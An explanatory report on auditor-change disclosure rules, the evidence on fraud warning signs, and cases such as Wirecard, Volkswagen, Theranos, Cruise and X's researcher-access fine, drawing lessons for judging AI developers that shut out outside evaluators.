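It makes sense to treat managers and auditors differently, because managers control the evidence and auditors don't. For the same reason, outsiders should be less forgiving of a developer that says it couldn't assess its own model than of an evaluator that says it couldn't assess the model, unless nobody knows how to run the test.

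### How a change of auditor becomes public

A company that doesn't like its auditor's questions can look for another auditor, but a listed company in the United States has to disclose the change publicly. It does this under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K, the form for reporting important events, and has four business days to file. PLI's *The Mysteries of Form 10-K Item 9 and Reporting Auditor Changes* explains that the company can't wait until its annual report to disclose the change. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the departure of one auditor and the hiring of the next are separate events, so the company files the form for each.

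The company must state whether the auditor resigned, declined to stand for re-election or was dismissed. Another law firm's guide, Cooley's *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*, advises companies to use these exact words and avoid vague phrases such as "parted ways".

The company must also disclose any disagreements with the departing auditor during its two most recent financial years and the months since, including those about the scope of the audit as well as accounting. If there were none, it has to say so. The economic models of disclosure assumed that a seller can keep quiet but can't lie. This rule makes keeping quiet difficult too, because a company that wants to hide a dispute has to make a false public statement.

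Some other matters count as "reportable events" even without a disagreement. Perkins Coie's examples include new and unresolved information that casts serious doubt on earlier audit reports. Under AS 2401, possible fraud, or risk factors that point to it, may also qualify.

The company must then show the former auditor the disclosure and ask for a letter stating whether the auditor agrees with it, which the company files publicly. The company can file the letter up to ten business days after the form, according to *Item 4.01 Content Requirements of SEC Form 8-K Filings*. If the auditor declines to write one, SEC staff expect the company to disclose that. The auditor may not be a neutral witness, because it has its own reputation to protect, but it knows what happened and can contradict the company in public.

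Dismissal and resignation differ in who ended the relationship. A company may dismiss its auditor because of the fee, because it has outgrown a small firm, or because the auditor was about to find a problem. An auditor gives up income when it resigns, and under ISA 705 it should resign if the obstruction is serious enough, so a resignation may mean that the auditor no longer trusts the client. But an auditor can also resign for reasons unrelated to the client, such as the PCAOB revoking its registration. The company must then disclose the revocation, because SEC staff consider it necessary for understanding why the auditor left.

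Opinion shopping is looking for an auditor who will accept what the present one won't. A company might want to count a disputed sale as this year's revenue, ask several firms how they would treat it, and then hire the one with the most convenient answer. The rules don't forbid asking other firms for advice, because doing so is legitimate and the present auditor may be wrong. But the company has to disclose certain consultations it had with the new auditor before hiring it. With the client's permission, the new auditor can also question the old one, who may have a duty to disclose possible fraud. If the client refuses, the new auditor has another reason to be careful.

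These filings also help outsiders judge whether a resignation is unusual, because they show how often auditors resign. Audit Analytics' *Understanding the Auditor Changes database* describes a commercial database of changes reported since 2000. No comparable register covers AI evaluators, so outsiders learn of a change mainly when one of the parties mentions it or when a familiar evaluator is missing from a system card.

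### Equivalents in AI evaluation

Most of the auditors' warning signs have an obvious counterpart in AI, but each would be harder to interpret, for three main reasons.

AI evaluators have no agreed standards. A financial auditor who asks to watch a stock count can point to rules on what counts as sufficient evidence. An AI evaluator might ask for a version of the model without safeguards, or for three weeks instead of one, and the developer could honestly disagree about whether the test requires it. The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions, published in 2026, are a start, but no developer has to accept them.

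Auditors are also licensed, while AI evaluators are not. An audit firm that loses its PCAOB registration can no longer audit listed companies in the United States, which gives it a reason to refuse a client's improper demands. Because anyone can set up as an AI evaluator, some will be too easy on developers, and others will be careless or incompetent. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to turn some evaluators away, but a listed company can seldom give that reason for rejecting every available audit firm.

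The third and probably most important difference is that AI developers have no general duty to be audited. A listed company that dismisses its auditor must find another, so the dismissal only delays the check. An AI developer can stop using an evaluator without replacing it, and unless lawmakers copy the auditing rules, it usually won't have to announce this or explain why.

| Sign in a financial audit | Nearest equivalent in AI evaluation | Where the match fails |
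|---|---|---|
| Management denies access to records, facilities or staff | The developer withholds model versions, logs, internal test results or interviews | No agreed standard defines the access an evaluator needs, and some access carries a real risk of leaks |
| Management delays providing information | The model or its documentation reaches the evaluator late | Developers often finish models shortly before release, and there is no normal timetable to compare with |
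| Management imposes undue time pressure | The evaluator gets a few days before the launch | Listed companies face legal filing deadlines, whereas a developer usually picks its own launch date and could move it |
| Management complains about the audit or puts pressure on the auditor's staff | The developer attacks the evaluator's methods or asks for different people | Test methods are new and evaluators have no licence, so the complaint has a better chance of being justified |
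| Management objects to private meetings between the auditor and the board | The evaluator can speak only to the team that built or manages the model | A voluntary evaluator may have no right to report to the board |
| A scope limitation leads to a disclaimer of opinion | The evaluator announces that it could not reach a conclusion | There is no required wording, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent the announcement |
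| The company dismisses its auditor | The developer stops inviting an evaluator it used before | The developer need not file a notice, publish a reply from the evaluator or hire a replacement |
| The auditor resigns | The evaluator declines further work | The evaluator may simply lack staff, and it may not be free to give its reasons |
| The company shops for an opinion | The developer switches to an evaluator with easier tests or a narrower question | Evaluators measure different things, so outsiders may be unable to tell which test is easier |

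## How well do such warning signs predict fraud?

Accounting researchers have measured how often some of the auditors' warning signs appear at dishonest and honest companies. Several signs predict trouble, but the measured effects are modest, and fraud is uncommon enough that most companies showing any one sign are probably innocent.

### How common is fraud?

Nobody can count frauds that stay hidden, so Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated their number from the collapse of Arthur Andersen, an audit firm whose clients included about a fifth of large American listed companies. When Andersen's client Enron fell into scandal in late 2001, suspicion spread to the firm's other clients, and all of them had to find new auditors. The new auditors, journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) all had good reason to look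 hard for old frauds.

Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. They counted only misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred it. One of their measures was restatements, which are corrections to published accounts, excluding corrections of clerical errors. Their figures imply that 51 of the former Andersen clients (14.4 percent) had such misreporting exposed, against 117 of the others (4.9 percent). If the two groups were equally dishonest and the extra scrutiny exposed all the misreporting, then ordinary scrutiny caught about a third of it (4.9/14.4).

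Adding the frauds that auditors had helped to expose gave almost the same estimate of the share of frauds that come to light, 33 percent (95 percent confidence interval 24 to 45 percent). In an average year, about 3.4 percent of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing 3.4 percent by 0.33 gives the main estimate, that about 10 percent of large listed companies were committing securities fraud in any given year (interval 7 to 14 percent).

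The method works only if Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. Dyck and colleagues checked this with eight measures of fraud for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were more dishonest. They also found no significant difference between the groups in 2004 to 2006, after the extra scrutiny had faded. The method also assumes that the scrutiny exposed all fraud, which is surely too strong, but any fraud the scrutiny missed would make the true rate higher than the estimate.

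The definition of fraud makes a larger difference. The 10 percent refers to alleged frauds, since the companies settled the lawsuits and no court ruled on intent. The estimate is 2.5 percent for the narrower group of frauds that auditors can detect, and 41 percent for misreporting more serious than a clerical error. A base rate for AI developers "hiding something" would vary just as widely, depending on whether it covered every unflattering test result or only serious dangers.

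### Why most alarms are false

*The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors* (Beneish and Vorst, 2022) examines seven statistical models for detecting fraud from a company's published figures. An example from the Kelley School of Business, where Beneish teaches, assumes that 0.6 percent of companies are fraudulent. The newer models catch 70 percent of the fraudulent companies but also flag 40 percent of the honest ones. The table shows the results per 1,000 companies at this base rate and at the 10 percent rate from Dyck and colleagues.

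| Per 1,000 companies | If 6 are fraudulent | If 100 are fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds flagged | 4.2 | 70 |
| Frauds missed | 1.8 | 30 |
| Honest companies flagged | 398 | 360 |
| Chance that a flagged company is fraudulent | 1% | 16% |

At the lower base rate, someone following up the flags would investigate about 95 honest companies for every fraud. Some of these apparent false alarms may be undiscovered frauds. If the six known frauds are only a third of the total, another 12 are hidden, and a model that detects hidden frauds equally well would flag about eight of them. The chance that a flagged company is fraudulent would then rise from 1 percent to about 3 percent.

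Whether such a model is worth using depends on what each kind of mistake costs. An auditor who follows up a false alarm pays for extra work and may lose the client. An investor who sells the shares of an honest company loses only the profit those shares would have made. Beneish and Vorst found that all seven models were too costly for auditors, but one of the oldest gave investors a net benefit. Several were also worthwhile for regulators, who can open only a limited number of investigations anyway. A weak sign can therefore justify a small step, such as asking a question privately, even when it can't justify a larger one.

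### Lists drawn only from proven frauds

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly surveys its members about cases they have worked on. Its 2024 report covers 1,921 cases in which people defrauded the organisations they worked for. In 84 percent of these cases, the fraudster had shown at least one behavioural red flag before being caught. The most common was living beyond one's means, at 39 percent. About one in eight fraudsters had control issues or was unwilling to share duties, which is probably the closest of the common flags to resisting scrutiny.

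These figures cannot show how well the signs predict fraud, because the survey has no comparison group of honest employees. If 13 percent of honest employees also live beyond their means, the sign is three times as common among fraudsters and is worth noticing, but if 39 percent do, it is equally common in both groups and has no predictive value. The 84 percent is even harder to interpret, because almost anyone will show at least one sign if the list is long enough. If 20 unrelated signs each applied to 5 percent of honest employees, about 64 percent of honest employees would show at least one.

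An investigator who already knows who stole the money may also remember ordinary irritability as defensiveness. And the survey leaves out fraudsters who were never caught, who may have behaved differently. A list of AI red flags drawn from well-known scandals will have the same problems.

### When a company and its auditor part

The clearest recent figures on auditor resignations come from very small companies. Alexeyeva, Frii and colleagues (2026), in *Does Mandatory Auditing Reduce Fraud?*, studied 6,271 bankrupt Swedish firms that were small enough to choose whether to have an audit. When the auditor had resigned in the two years before bankruptcy, the authorities suspected a board member or chief executive of accounting fraud within two years after bankruptcy in 38.3 percent of cases, compared with 22.5 percent for the other firms. This corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2. When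 the auditor had resigned two to four years before bankruptcy, the authorities suspected fraud before the bankruptcy in 24.8 percent of cases, compared with 9.3 percent for the other firms, a ratio of about 3.

The link remained when Alexeyeva and colleagues controlled for the directors' criminal records, incomes and education, and when they counted convictions instead of suspicions. They found no consistent link with tax fraud. Some of the "resignations" they counted were cases in which the firm ended the relationship, which probably weakens the measured effect. Accounting fraud in Sweden can also mean neglecting the books altogether, a cruder offence than a large company would be likely to attempt.

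Two of their other results are relevant to AI. After bankruptcy, the authorities suspected accounting fraud at almost the same share of unaudited firms (24.3 percent) as audited ones (23.3 percent). The end of an audit was a much stronger sign of fraud than the absence of one, which supports treating an AI developer's withdrawal from scrutiny differently from a longstanding lack of openness. Resignations were also more strongly associated with accounting fraud when audits were voluntary, as most outside checks of AI developers are.

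For listed American companies, *Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk* (2018) adds a second sign, which is that the company announces an auditor's departure without naming a successor. Such a company was probably unprepared for the departure. The paper reports Lynch's (2008) finding that share prices fell by an average of 2.3 percent on these announcements, but did not move significantly when the company named the new auditor at the same time. The 2018 paper also assessed the risk of manipulated accounts, using a score calculated from the accounts rather than a count of proven frauds. This risk was highest when the auditor had resigned and the company had not named a successor, and either sign alone was much less informative.

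Auditor resignations can also come too late to be useful warnings. *Evidence on the association between financial restatements and auditor resignations* reports that a restatement sharply raises the odds that the auditor will resign, especially if the restatement involves fraud. In such cases the resignation adds little because the restatement has already disclosed the problem.

Auditor dismissals are harder to interpret because so many are routine. *Disclosures on auditor firings are useless in forecasting restatement trouble, study shows* (Roddel, 2021) describes Jeffrey Burks and Jennifer Stevens's study of about 1,400 dismissals. They found that the required disclosures about disagreements with the auditor did not help predict whether a company would later restate its accounts, because companies reported such problems too rarely and inconsistently.

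The date of the dismissal was more useful. Companies normally engage their auditor early in the financial year, so a company that dismisses its auditor in the second half, or during the checks after year-end, has changed its mind within months. Restatements were roughly 40 percent more likely after these late dismissals. If 10 in 100 companies would otherwise have restated their accounts, about 14 would do so after a late dismissal. *Determinants and consequences of auditor switching during fiscal year-end audit fieldwork* (2023) also found more restatements after changes during the year-end checks, even though these companies disclosed fewer problems than others that changed auditors.

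A late dismissal can still be reasonable. When the SEC asked Blue Wave Group why it had dismissed its auditor, the company replied that its main contact at the firm was still a student, and that it had kept the auditor longer than it wanted to because it had a report due. This answer was far more informative than the standard disclosure, which suggests that a specific question from someone with authority produces more information than a general duty to explain.

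A company may also change auditors to get a more favorable opinion, a practice called opinion shopping. Early researchers doubted that it worked, because companies that changed auditors did not generally receive better opinions afterwards. In *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?* (2000), Clive Lennox argued that the new auditor's opinion should instead be compared with the one the old auditor would have given. A company in poor condition might receive a critical opinion from its new auditor and still have avoided a worse one from the old.

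Lennox used data on British listed companies to model how the auditor's opinion depended on a company's condition and on whether it had changed auditors. He then predicted the opinion each company would have received if it had made the opposite choice about keeping or changing its auditor. Unfavourable opinions would have been more common, so companies seemed to be shopping successfully for favourable ones. This result includes companies that kept their auditor, since a company with a lenient auditor has a reason to stay. A long relationship with the same checker is therefore only mildly reassuring.

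Lennox's conclusion depends on the accuracy of predictions about audit opinions that were never issued. Also, a company that gets a more favorable opinion is not necessarily committing fraud. According to the 2018 paper, the wider evidence on whether auditor changes are associated with manipulated earnings is mixed, and some researchers found no increase in manipulation after a change.

### Late accounts

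A company that can't file its accounts on time may be hiding a problem, but it may also have lost its finance director or bought a business with messy books. American companies must give a reason when they file late, but as with dismissals, the company's own explanation can be unreliable. In 2021 the SEC charged eight companies that had left out of their explanations that they expected to correct their accounts. They announced the corrections within two weeks, and all eight agreed to pay penalties.

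Lateness also overlaps with other signs. Companies that announce their annual results late are more likely to change auditors afterwards, and tend to move to a firm that can meet their timetable. The delay and the new auditor may therefore reflect a single scheduling problem rather than two independent warnings.

### Companies that stop reporting

The closest corporate parallel to an AI developer's withdrawal is "going dark", when a company deregisters its shares with the SEC and stops publishing the required accounts, while investors continue to trade the shares. American companies could do this if they had fewer than 300 registered shareholders, or fewer than 500 if their assets were small. A bank or broker holding shares for thousands of clients counted as one shareholder, so some companies with many investors could also go dark.

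*Why Do Firms Go Dark?* (Leuz, Triantis and Wang, 2008) compared 484 companies that stopped reporting between 1998 and 2004 with 2,061 that were eligible to stop but had not. Share prices of the companies that stopped fell by about 10 percent on average around the announcement, even though these companies usually said they were saving shareholders money.

Many companies that stopped reporting, or "went dark", probably did so to save money. They were smaller, grew more slowly and were in greater financial difficulty than those that kept reporting. The number going dark jumped from 67 in 2002 to 198 in 2003, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Does Sarbanes-Oxley Hurt Shareholders and Hide Poor Management?*, after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a response to Enron, made reporting more expensive. *Why Do Firms Go Dark?* (Marosi and Massoud, 2007) also found that compliance costs drove the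 decisions. The fall in share prices is compatible with this motive, because a company that gives up reporting to save money may be in worse shape than investors had realised.

But Leuz and colleagues also found signs that some insiders wanted less scrutiny. Companies were more likely to go dark if they had few independent directors, no institutional investors, or more spare cash than good uses for it, which managers could misspend. Spare cash mattered most where the board was weak. Companies were less likely to go dark if state law would still require them to give shareholders financial accounts, even though those accounts cost far less to produce than SEC reports.

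The two motives can be compared by how much each factor raised a company's chance of going dark. That chance was 2.8 percent for an average company in the sample. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of financial distress raised it by 60 percent, compared with 36 percent for spare cash and 14 percent for a measure of questionable accounting. Leuz and colleagues did not sort the companies into honest and self-serving groups, and many managers may have had both motives. The researchers conclude that going dark is "neither completely benign nor simply opportunistic".

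The companies' behavior afterwards is better evidence of their motives. Only 44 of the 484 put financial statements on the web, and another 17 were willing to send them to potential investors who asked. A company that only wanted to escape expensive rules could have kept publishing simple accounts, though some may have stopped because they thought investors would put little trust in voluntary figures.

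Lawsuit counts can't settle whether going dark predicts fraud. People sued 5.8 percent of the companies that went dark and 7.2 percent of the comparison group, and only one suit alleged a fraud committed after a company had gone dark. This could mean that going dark has little to do with fraud, but Leuz and colleagues point out that the lack of reliable information may itself prevent lawsuits. Similarly, if an AI developer shut outsiders out, a clean record afterwards would be weak evidence of innocence, because outsiders would be less able to find wrongdoing.

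### Wirecard and Super Micro

Wirecard, a German payments company, joined the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies, in 2018. After the Financial Times questioned whether much of its business was real, Wirecard hired KPMG in October 2019 to carry out a special audit. Much of Wirecard's reported profit came from partner companies abroad that supposedly processed payments on its behalf. The proceeds were supposedly held in bank accounts run by a trustee.

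KPMG asked for bank records and the partners' transaction data. Some documents arrived late or not at all, and Wirecard repeatedly postponed interviews. In April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not determine whether the revenue from these partners in 2016 to 2018 existed. Days before the report, Wirecard had announced that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence of manipulated accounts, which made KPMG's failure to verify the revenue sound as if it had cleared the company.

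In June 2020 Wirecard's regular auditor, EY, refused to approve the 2019 accounts because €1.9 billion was missing. Wirecard conceded that the money probably did not exist, and it filed for insolvency a week after EY's refusal. In 2022 a Munich court declared its accounts for 2017 and 2018 void. Prosecutors charged the former chief executive, Markus Braun, and two other managers, and their trial opened that December. One of them, Oliver Bellenhaus, testified that the partner business was a sham, while Braun denied the charges. EY had approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined the firm €500,000 for failures in that work and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest.

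Super Micro Computer, an American maker of servers used for AI, showed more of the warning signs that the statistical studies support. In August 2024 the short seller Hindenburg Research accused it of manipulating its accounts, and the next day Super Micro said its annual report would be late. EY, which had become its auditor the year before, resigned that October in the middle of the annual audit, saying it could no longer rely on what management and the board's audit committee told it. Super Micro had no replacement auditor ready. It had also paid $17.5 million in 2020 to settle SEC charges that it had booked revenue too early.

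In December 2024 a special committee of Super Micro's board reported that it had found no evidence of misconduct by management and that the facts did not support EY's conclusions. The committee was part of the company, so its report was weak evidence by itself. Better evidence came in February 2025, when the new auditor, BDO, approved the accounts that EY had refused to be associated with. Super Micro did not have to restate earlier accounts. BDO did find serious weaknesses in the company's internal controls, so EY's concerns had some basis. Approved accounts also don't rule out other kinds of wrongdoing.

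Wirecard and Super Micro differed mainly in what happened after the warning. An honest company with €1.9 billion in the bank can prove it within days, but Wirecard still couldn't after months of requests. Super Micro let another auditor examine the disputed accounts, and within about three months that auditor had enough evidence for an opinion. Two famous cases can't show how often this difference separates guilty companies from innocent ones. But it fits the economic theory, in which silence is most damning when evidence is easy to show and an honest company would certainly have it.

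### Which signs deserve most weight

The warning sign that deserves the most weight is a company's continued failure to produce evidence that would be easy to provide and would settle the question, especially if it won't show that evidence to a second checker either. Nobody seems to have measured how much more common this is among fraudulent companies than honest ones, so the ranking is based on theory and on cases like Wirecard.

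A checker's resignation and a dismissal partway through a check rank next, particularly when nobody is ready to take over. Both have statistical support as warning signs, but neither is convincing alone, since even a likelihood ratio of 3 raises a 10 percent probability of fraud only to 25 percent. Stopping disclosure altogether is harder to rank because a company in financial trouble has an honest reason to do it. It is more suspicious if the company can easily afford the scrutiny or also stops disclosures that cost almost nothing.

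A single late document deserves little weight, as does a change of outside reviewer between one review and the next. The company's own explanation deserves very little weight unless someone can check it. Behavioural signs known only from proven frauds should count for almost nothing until someone finds out how many honest people show them too.

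## What happened when technology companies shut outsiders out?

Unlike financial auditors, AI evaluators test products, so their closest parallels are people who tried to check technology companies' products and were obstructed. At Theranos, Volkswagen, Uber and Cruise, the company withheld a specific fact from the people checking it, and the fact later came out. Social media platforms that cut off researchers are harder to judge because, for most of them, nobody has shown that they were protecting a particular secret.

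### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and claimed that its device could run many different tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. Private investors valued the company at $9 billion, according to Axios' *SEC charges Theranos CEO Elizabeth Holmes with "massive fraud"* (2018). Outsiders never had much chance to check the claim. Theranos published almost no data in scientific journals, saying that bigger testing companies might steal its secrets. In *Bad Blood* (2018), John Carreyrou, the Wall Street Journal reporter who exposed the company, describes how it refused to show its laboratory to a consultant working for the pharmacy chain Walgreens. Walgreens went ahead with a partnership anyway. Theranos had been secretive for years, so anyone watching only for companies that withdraw from outside scrutiny would have missed it.

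Theranos had to let government inspectors in, but it could influence what they saw. It kept ordinary commercial machines in an upstairs laboratory and its own devices in one downstairs. Carreyrou reports that when a state inspector visited in December 2013, managers told staff not to enter or leave the downstairs laboratory, and the inspector saw only the one upstairs.

Managers inside the company knew how little the device could do. The SEC later alleged that it performed only about 12 of the more than 200 tests the company offered, and that other manufacturers' machines did most of the rest. Holmes had also sent Walgreens a favourable report on the technology bearing the logo of the drug company Pfizer, which she admitted at her trial she had added herself. A Pfizer scientist who reviewed the technology had found the company's answers to his questions evasive.

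Two young Theranos employees, Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, raised concerns, and the company's lawyers threatened both of them after they left. Carreyrou published his first article in October 2015. Federal inspectors, whom Cheung had alerted, found problems that put patients in immediate danger, and Theranos later voided two years of results from its own devices. The SEC charged the company, Holmes and its former president with raising more than $700 million by fraud (SEC, *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud*, 2018). The alleged false statements included some made in product demonstrations (Brennan, *SEC Charges Theranos With Widespread Fraud*, 2018). In 2022 one jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors, though not patients, and another convicted the former president of defrauding both.

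### Volkswagen

American regulators could test Volkswagen's diesel cars in a laboratory, which was all the access their rules called for. But the cars contained software that detected the test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during it. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

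In 2014 researchers from West Virginia University reported that Volkswagen's diesels were far dirtier on the road than in the laboratory. When the EPA and California's air regulator asked why, Volkswagen spent more than a year blaming technical problems and unusual driving conditions. In December 2014 it recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update that it said would fix the problem. Volkswagen later admitted in its plea agreement that the update also helped the cars better recognise a test from the position of the steering wheel.

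Some of Volkswagen's staff knew the real answer throughout. After learning of the university's results in 2014, a manager wrote to a colleague, "It should first be decided whether we are honest." The FBI quoted this email when it charged him. Prosecutors also charged another employee who, according to Automotive Fleet, had been a liaison to the regulators from March to July 2015.

California's regulator tested repaired cars and found they still polluted too much. The two agencies then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company gave a proper explanation, and it admitted the cheating in September 2015. Volkswagen's general counsel told the court that employees kept deleting files even after that, according to the Los Angeles Times (2017). Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies over some 590,000 cars and paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion, according to the US Department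 of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

Volkswagen answered the regulators' questions, ran tests and organised a recall, so an observer counting refusals would have found very few. The regulators made progress because they had independent measurements and could withhold an approval that Volkswagen needed.

### Uber's Greyball

Uber started carrying passengers in Portland, Oregon, in December 2014 without a permit. City officers tried to catch it by ordering rides through the app like any customer. One officer booked four rides outside a concert hall within half an hour, and all four drivers cancelled.

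In March 2017, The New York Times revealed that Uber used a tool called Greyball to identify officials and keep them from getting rides. Uber's general counsel had approved the tool. Portland investigated, and its Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017) found that Uber had tagged 17 accounts, 16 of them belonging to government officials, and had denied 29 ride requests over two weeks.

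Uber said it had created the program to prevent fraud and protect drivers (Fortune, 2017). This was probably true but incomplete. Greyball belonged to a wider program for excluding people who Uber thought were misusing its service, but a tool built for a good reason can also be used against inspectors. Uber's first reply to the city left out much of what officials had asked for. Officials sent their questions again, and ten days later Uber admitted what it had done. Its rival Lyft denied ever using such a tool, and the city found no evidence that it had.

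Portland also examined whether Uber kept evading inspections after it got a permit in April 2015. Officers used the app to order some of the cars they inspected, but at the airport they walked up to waiting cars without using it. If Uber had been sending its best drivers to officers, the cars ordered through the app should have done better in inspections than the cars at the airport. The bureau found no marked difference. It concluded that there was no sign of evasion after the permit, but accepted that this did not prove there had been none.

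Suspicion also spread to other cities. London's transport authority cited Greyball among its reasons for refusing to renew Uber's licence in 2017, but Uber replied that an independent review had found no such use of the tool in Britain, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Transport for London decides not to renew Uber London's private hire licence*.

### Cruise

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. Regulators looking into a crash depended largely on the company's reports and video. On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise taxi, which ran her over and stopped. The taxi did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

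The US Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes what Cruise told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). On a video call the morning after the crash, employees summarised it without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed the dragging, but technical problems kept that part from playing. The written report they filed that afternoon also left out the dragging, even though the form asked for details of what happened after the crash. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day, but it did not correct the written report and left out the dragging again in another report ten days after the crash.

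A law firm that Cruise hired reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before that first call. It said staff had expected the video to make the dragging clear without explanation. The firm found no proof that they had meant to deceive regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude. That November, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation, and paid a $500,000 fine.

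The full video is the best evidence in Cruise's favour, since a company determined to hide the dragging would be unlikely to hand it over within a day. But Cruise had plenty of time to correct the report, which would have taken one sentence. Because of the omission, California revoked its licence, and NHTSA imposed a further penalty of $1.5 million for the incomplete reports (Chapman 2024, *NHTSA*). Another driver had started the crash, and Cruise might well have survived it if its reports had been complete.

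### Facebook's ad researchers and CrowdTangle

Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University ran the Ad Observatory, which studied political advertising on Facebook. Thousands of volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the ads Facebook showed them, along with Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing each one. Facebook ran its own public library of political ads, but the volunteers' copies let the researchers look for ads the library had missed and study how advertisers chose their targets.

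Facebook told the researchers to stop in October 2020 and disabled their accounts in August 2021. It said the extension endangered users' privacy and cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). An FTC official replied publicly that the settlement did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research. Facebook then acknowledged that the settlement had not obliged it to close the accounts. The company had some reason to worry about privacy, because it had let a researcher's app collect data for Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. But Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and was satisfied that it respected privacy.

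Nobody has published evidence that Facebook disabled the accounts to hide a particular finding. Weeks later a former employee, Frances Haugen, released thousands of internal documents, but the best known were about other matters, such as Instagram's effect on teenagers. Facebook did have reason to dislike the research. That December, Edelson, McCoy and colleagues in Belgium reported that Facebook missed more undeclared political ads than it caught. So Facebook gave a bad legal reason for cutting off people who were likely to embarrass it. That is suspicious, but it is much weaker evidence than there was against Volkswagen.

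CrowdTangle, a tool Facebook bought in 2016, showed journalists and researchers which public posts were getting the most reactions. Reporters used it to publish lists of popular posts, which right-wing commentators often dominated. The New York Times reported in 2021 that some executives disliked the impression this gave and had argued over how much data to share. Facebook's parent company, Meta, closed CrowdTangle in August 2024. Meta said the tool gave an incomplete picture because the posts with the most reactions are not always the ones most people see. It also said its new Content Library was better.

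Meta's criticism of CrowdTangle was correct, and the new library did add some data. But most journalists could not use it, and even approved researchers get a partial view. In *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) describe creating test accounts, recording every post that Instagram recommended to those accounts around two elections, and then looking for the same posts in the library. It excluded 49 percent of them because the accounts that posted them had too few followers.

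### Twitter, X and the European Union

Twitter used to let academic researchers download large numbers of posts for free. It ended this access in 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Musk said that scammers and bots were abusing free access. The company was also short of money and began selling the data, so its motive may have been largely financial. No internal document made public so far shows that it wanted to hide something in the posts, which anyone could still read one at a time.

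Free access then became a legal duty in Europe. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to give qualified researchers access to publicly accessible data, so that they can study risks such as election interference. The duty applied to Twitter, by then renamed X, from 28 August 2023. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, summarise what the European Commission found:

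- For five months X had no defined process for assessing applications and did not grant any.
- In May 2024 it accepted 4.7 percent of applications.
- It told the Commission of only three employees working on them, all part-time.
- It sometimes asked applicants for more information on one point and then rejected them on another.
- Its terms banned researchers from collecting public posts by automated means, known as scraping.

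X argued that, without guidance from the Commission, it had reasonably balanced access against its own legitimate interests, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision* (2025). The lack of guidance might explain a cautious reading of the law, but it does not explain why X went five months without a process. X also cited confidentiality, but Bekavac and Palmieri point out that it was selling equivalent access to anyone who paid $5,000 a month. Those sales undermine the confidentiality argument and suggest that X wanted money more than secrecy.

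There is better evidence that X disliked critical research. It sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had reported on hate speech on the platform, over how the group obtained data. In March 2024 a federal judge dismissed the suit and wrote that it was about "punishing the Defendants for their speech". X appealed.

The European Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. The rest was for misleading "verified" badges and a poor archive of advertisements. It was the first non-compliance decision under the Digital Services Act, according to *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026).

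Progress since then has been slow. In July 2026 the Commission accepted a plan under which X will give eligible researchers free access, process applications faster and stop banning them from scraping (European Commission, *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X has until January 2027 to carry out the plan, and an outside auditor will then check the results. A board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of its arrangements for the audit. The board had some reason to worry, because X was the only platform to receive a critical report in the first round of audits under the same law and then changed auditors, according to Bekavac and Palmieri.

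X and Musk are also asking an EU court to annul the decision. The US government applied in September 2026 to join the case on their side, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026). The government objects to how far European law can reach into American companies and their owners, which has little to do with whether researchers got their data.

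The outcome will matter to at least one AI developer, OpenAI. The Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), so OpenAI will also have to give researchers access to data. It is unclear how much researchers will gain, because most ChatGPT use is private and the duty that X broke covers only public data.

### Cuts that hid nothing, as far as anyone knows

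Reddit let people collect its posts for free until 2023, and many researchers relied on an archive of them called Pushshift. That spring Reddit cut off Pushshift and announced charges for heavy users of its data. Its chief executive said Reddit should not give valuable data for free to some of the world's largest companies, meaning those training AI models. When Reddit prepared to sell shares in 2024, its prospectus disclosed data licensing contracts worth $203 million. Researchers lost a good source, but no hidden scandal has emerged, and the contracts confirm that Reddit wanted to be paid for its data, as it had said.

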